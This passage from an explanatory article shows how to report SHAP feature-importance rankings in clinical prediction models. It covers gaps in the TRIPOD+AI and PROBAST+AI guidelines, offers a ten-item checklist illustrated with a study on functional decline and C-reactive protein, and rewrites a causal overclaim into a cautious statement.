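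The direction of cause is also unclear, because the team measured everything in one home visit. People with low vitamin D had a slightly higher predicted risk, but the team notes that people who walk badly may go outdoors less and get less sun. The data are from 2012, and nobody has tested the model in another population.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues followed the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the current checklist for papers about clinical prediction models, but it did not require any of their checks on the ranking. None of its 27 main items and 52 subitems mentions feature importance or SHAP. It requires confidence intervals for the model's performance, but not for any explanation of the model.

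Several items do help a reader judge a ranking. Authors must describe how they chose the initial predictors and any selection before modelling, define each predictor, report how they tuned the model, and provide enough detail for others to run it. They must also say whether the analysis code is available. The statement calls its items minimum recommendations, so a journal could ask for rank intervals without contradicting it.

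PROBAST+AI is a companion tool for judging the risk of bias in such models. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, it has 34 questions, 16 on developing a model and 18 on evaluating one. They cover four areas, which *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* lists as participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The analysis questions cover issues such as sample size, missing data and overfitting. None of the four areas is about explanations, so a paper can presumably get a good rating even if its ranking is unreliable.

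*Beyond AUC*, a guide for clinicians on prediction models in cancer, calls the lack of interpretability reporting a critical issue and recommends tools such as SHAP. A bar chart without intervals would meet that recommendation, but it wouldn't help readers judge whether the ranking is reliable.

### A reporting checklist

Until the guidelines cover rankings, authors can report the following. Most of it fits in a supplement, but the chart caption should give the score, the number of candidate variables and the rank intervals.

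1. State the question: association with the outcome, added prediction, shared credit, or what one trained model relies on.
2. Report the model's accuracy on new patients with an interval, next to that of a simple model such as age and sex.
3. Name the importance score, the software and its settings, including the version of SHAP, the background data and the patients used for scoring.
4. List every variable in the model and every available variable left out, with reasons.
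5. Show the correlations among the leading features, and mark any feature that is calculated from others, including ratios.
6. List the members of each group, and say how and when you formed the groups.
7. Give rank intervals, and say whether each resample repeated the variable selection, tuning and training.
8. Say how many random seeds you used and how much the top five changed between them.
9. Report what happened to the order when you dropped each leading feature, dropped whole groups, and added omitted variables.
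10. Print ties as ties, with a shared rank.

Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues cover most of this list. They fall short mainly on the ninth and tenth items, since they rank sex, height and C-reactive protein second, third and sixth although these variables' intervals overlap.

### An overconfident sentence, rewritten

Someone could easily summarise their results in a sentence like this invented one:

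"SHAP analysis revealed C-reactive protein as a key driver of functional decline and a promising target for treatment."

The team wrote nothing of the kind, and their numbers support a different statement:

"In a logistic regression with 20 variables, C-reactive protein ranked sixth by mean absolute SHAP value, with a 95 percent rank interval from 2 to 9. Adding five blood tests, including C-reactive protein, to age, sex, body measurements and blood pressure raised the area under the curve from 0.748 to 0.751. We measured blood and physical function at the same visit, so we cannot tell whether inflammation contributes to poor function, results from it, or shares a cause with it."

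The rewritten version drops "decline" because the study did not follow people over time, and "driver" and "target" because it could not identify causes. The first version might lead a clinic to start ordering the blood test, while the rewritten one would more sensibly lead it to test walking, grip and balance directly. The team notes that this takes a stopwatch, a grip meter and a few minutes.
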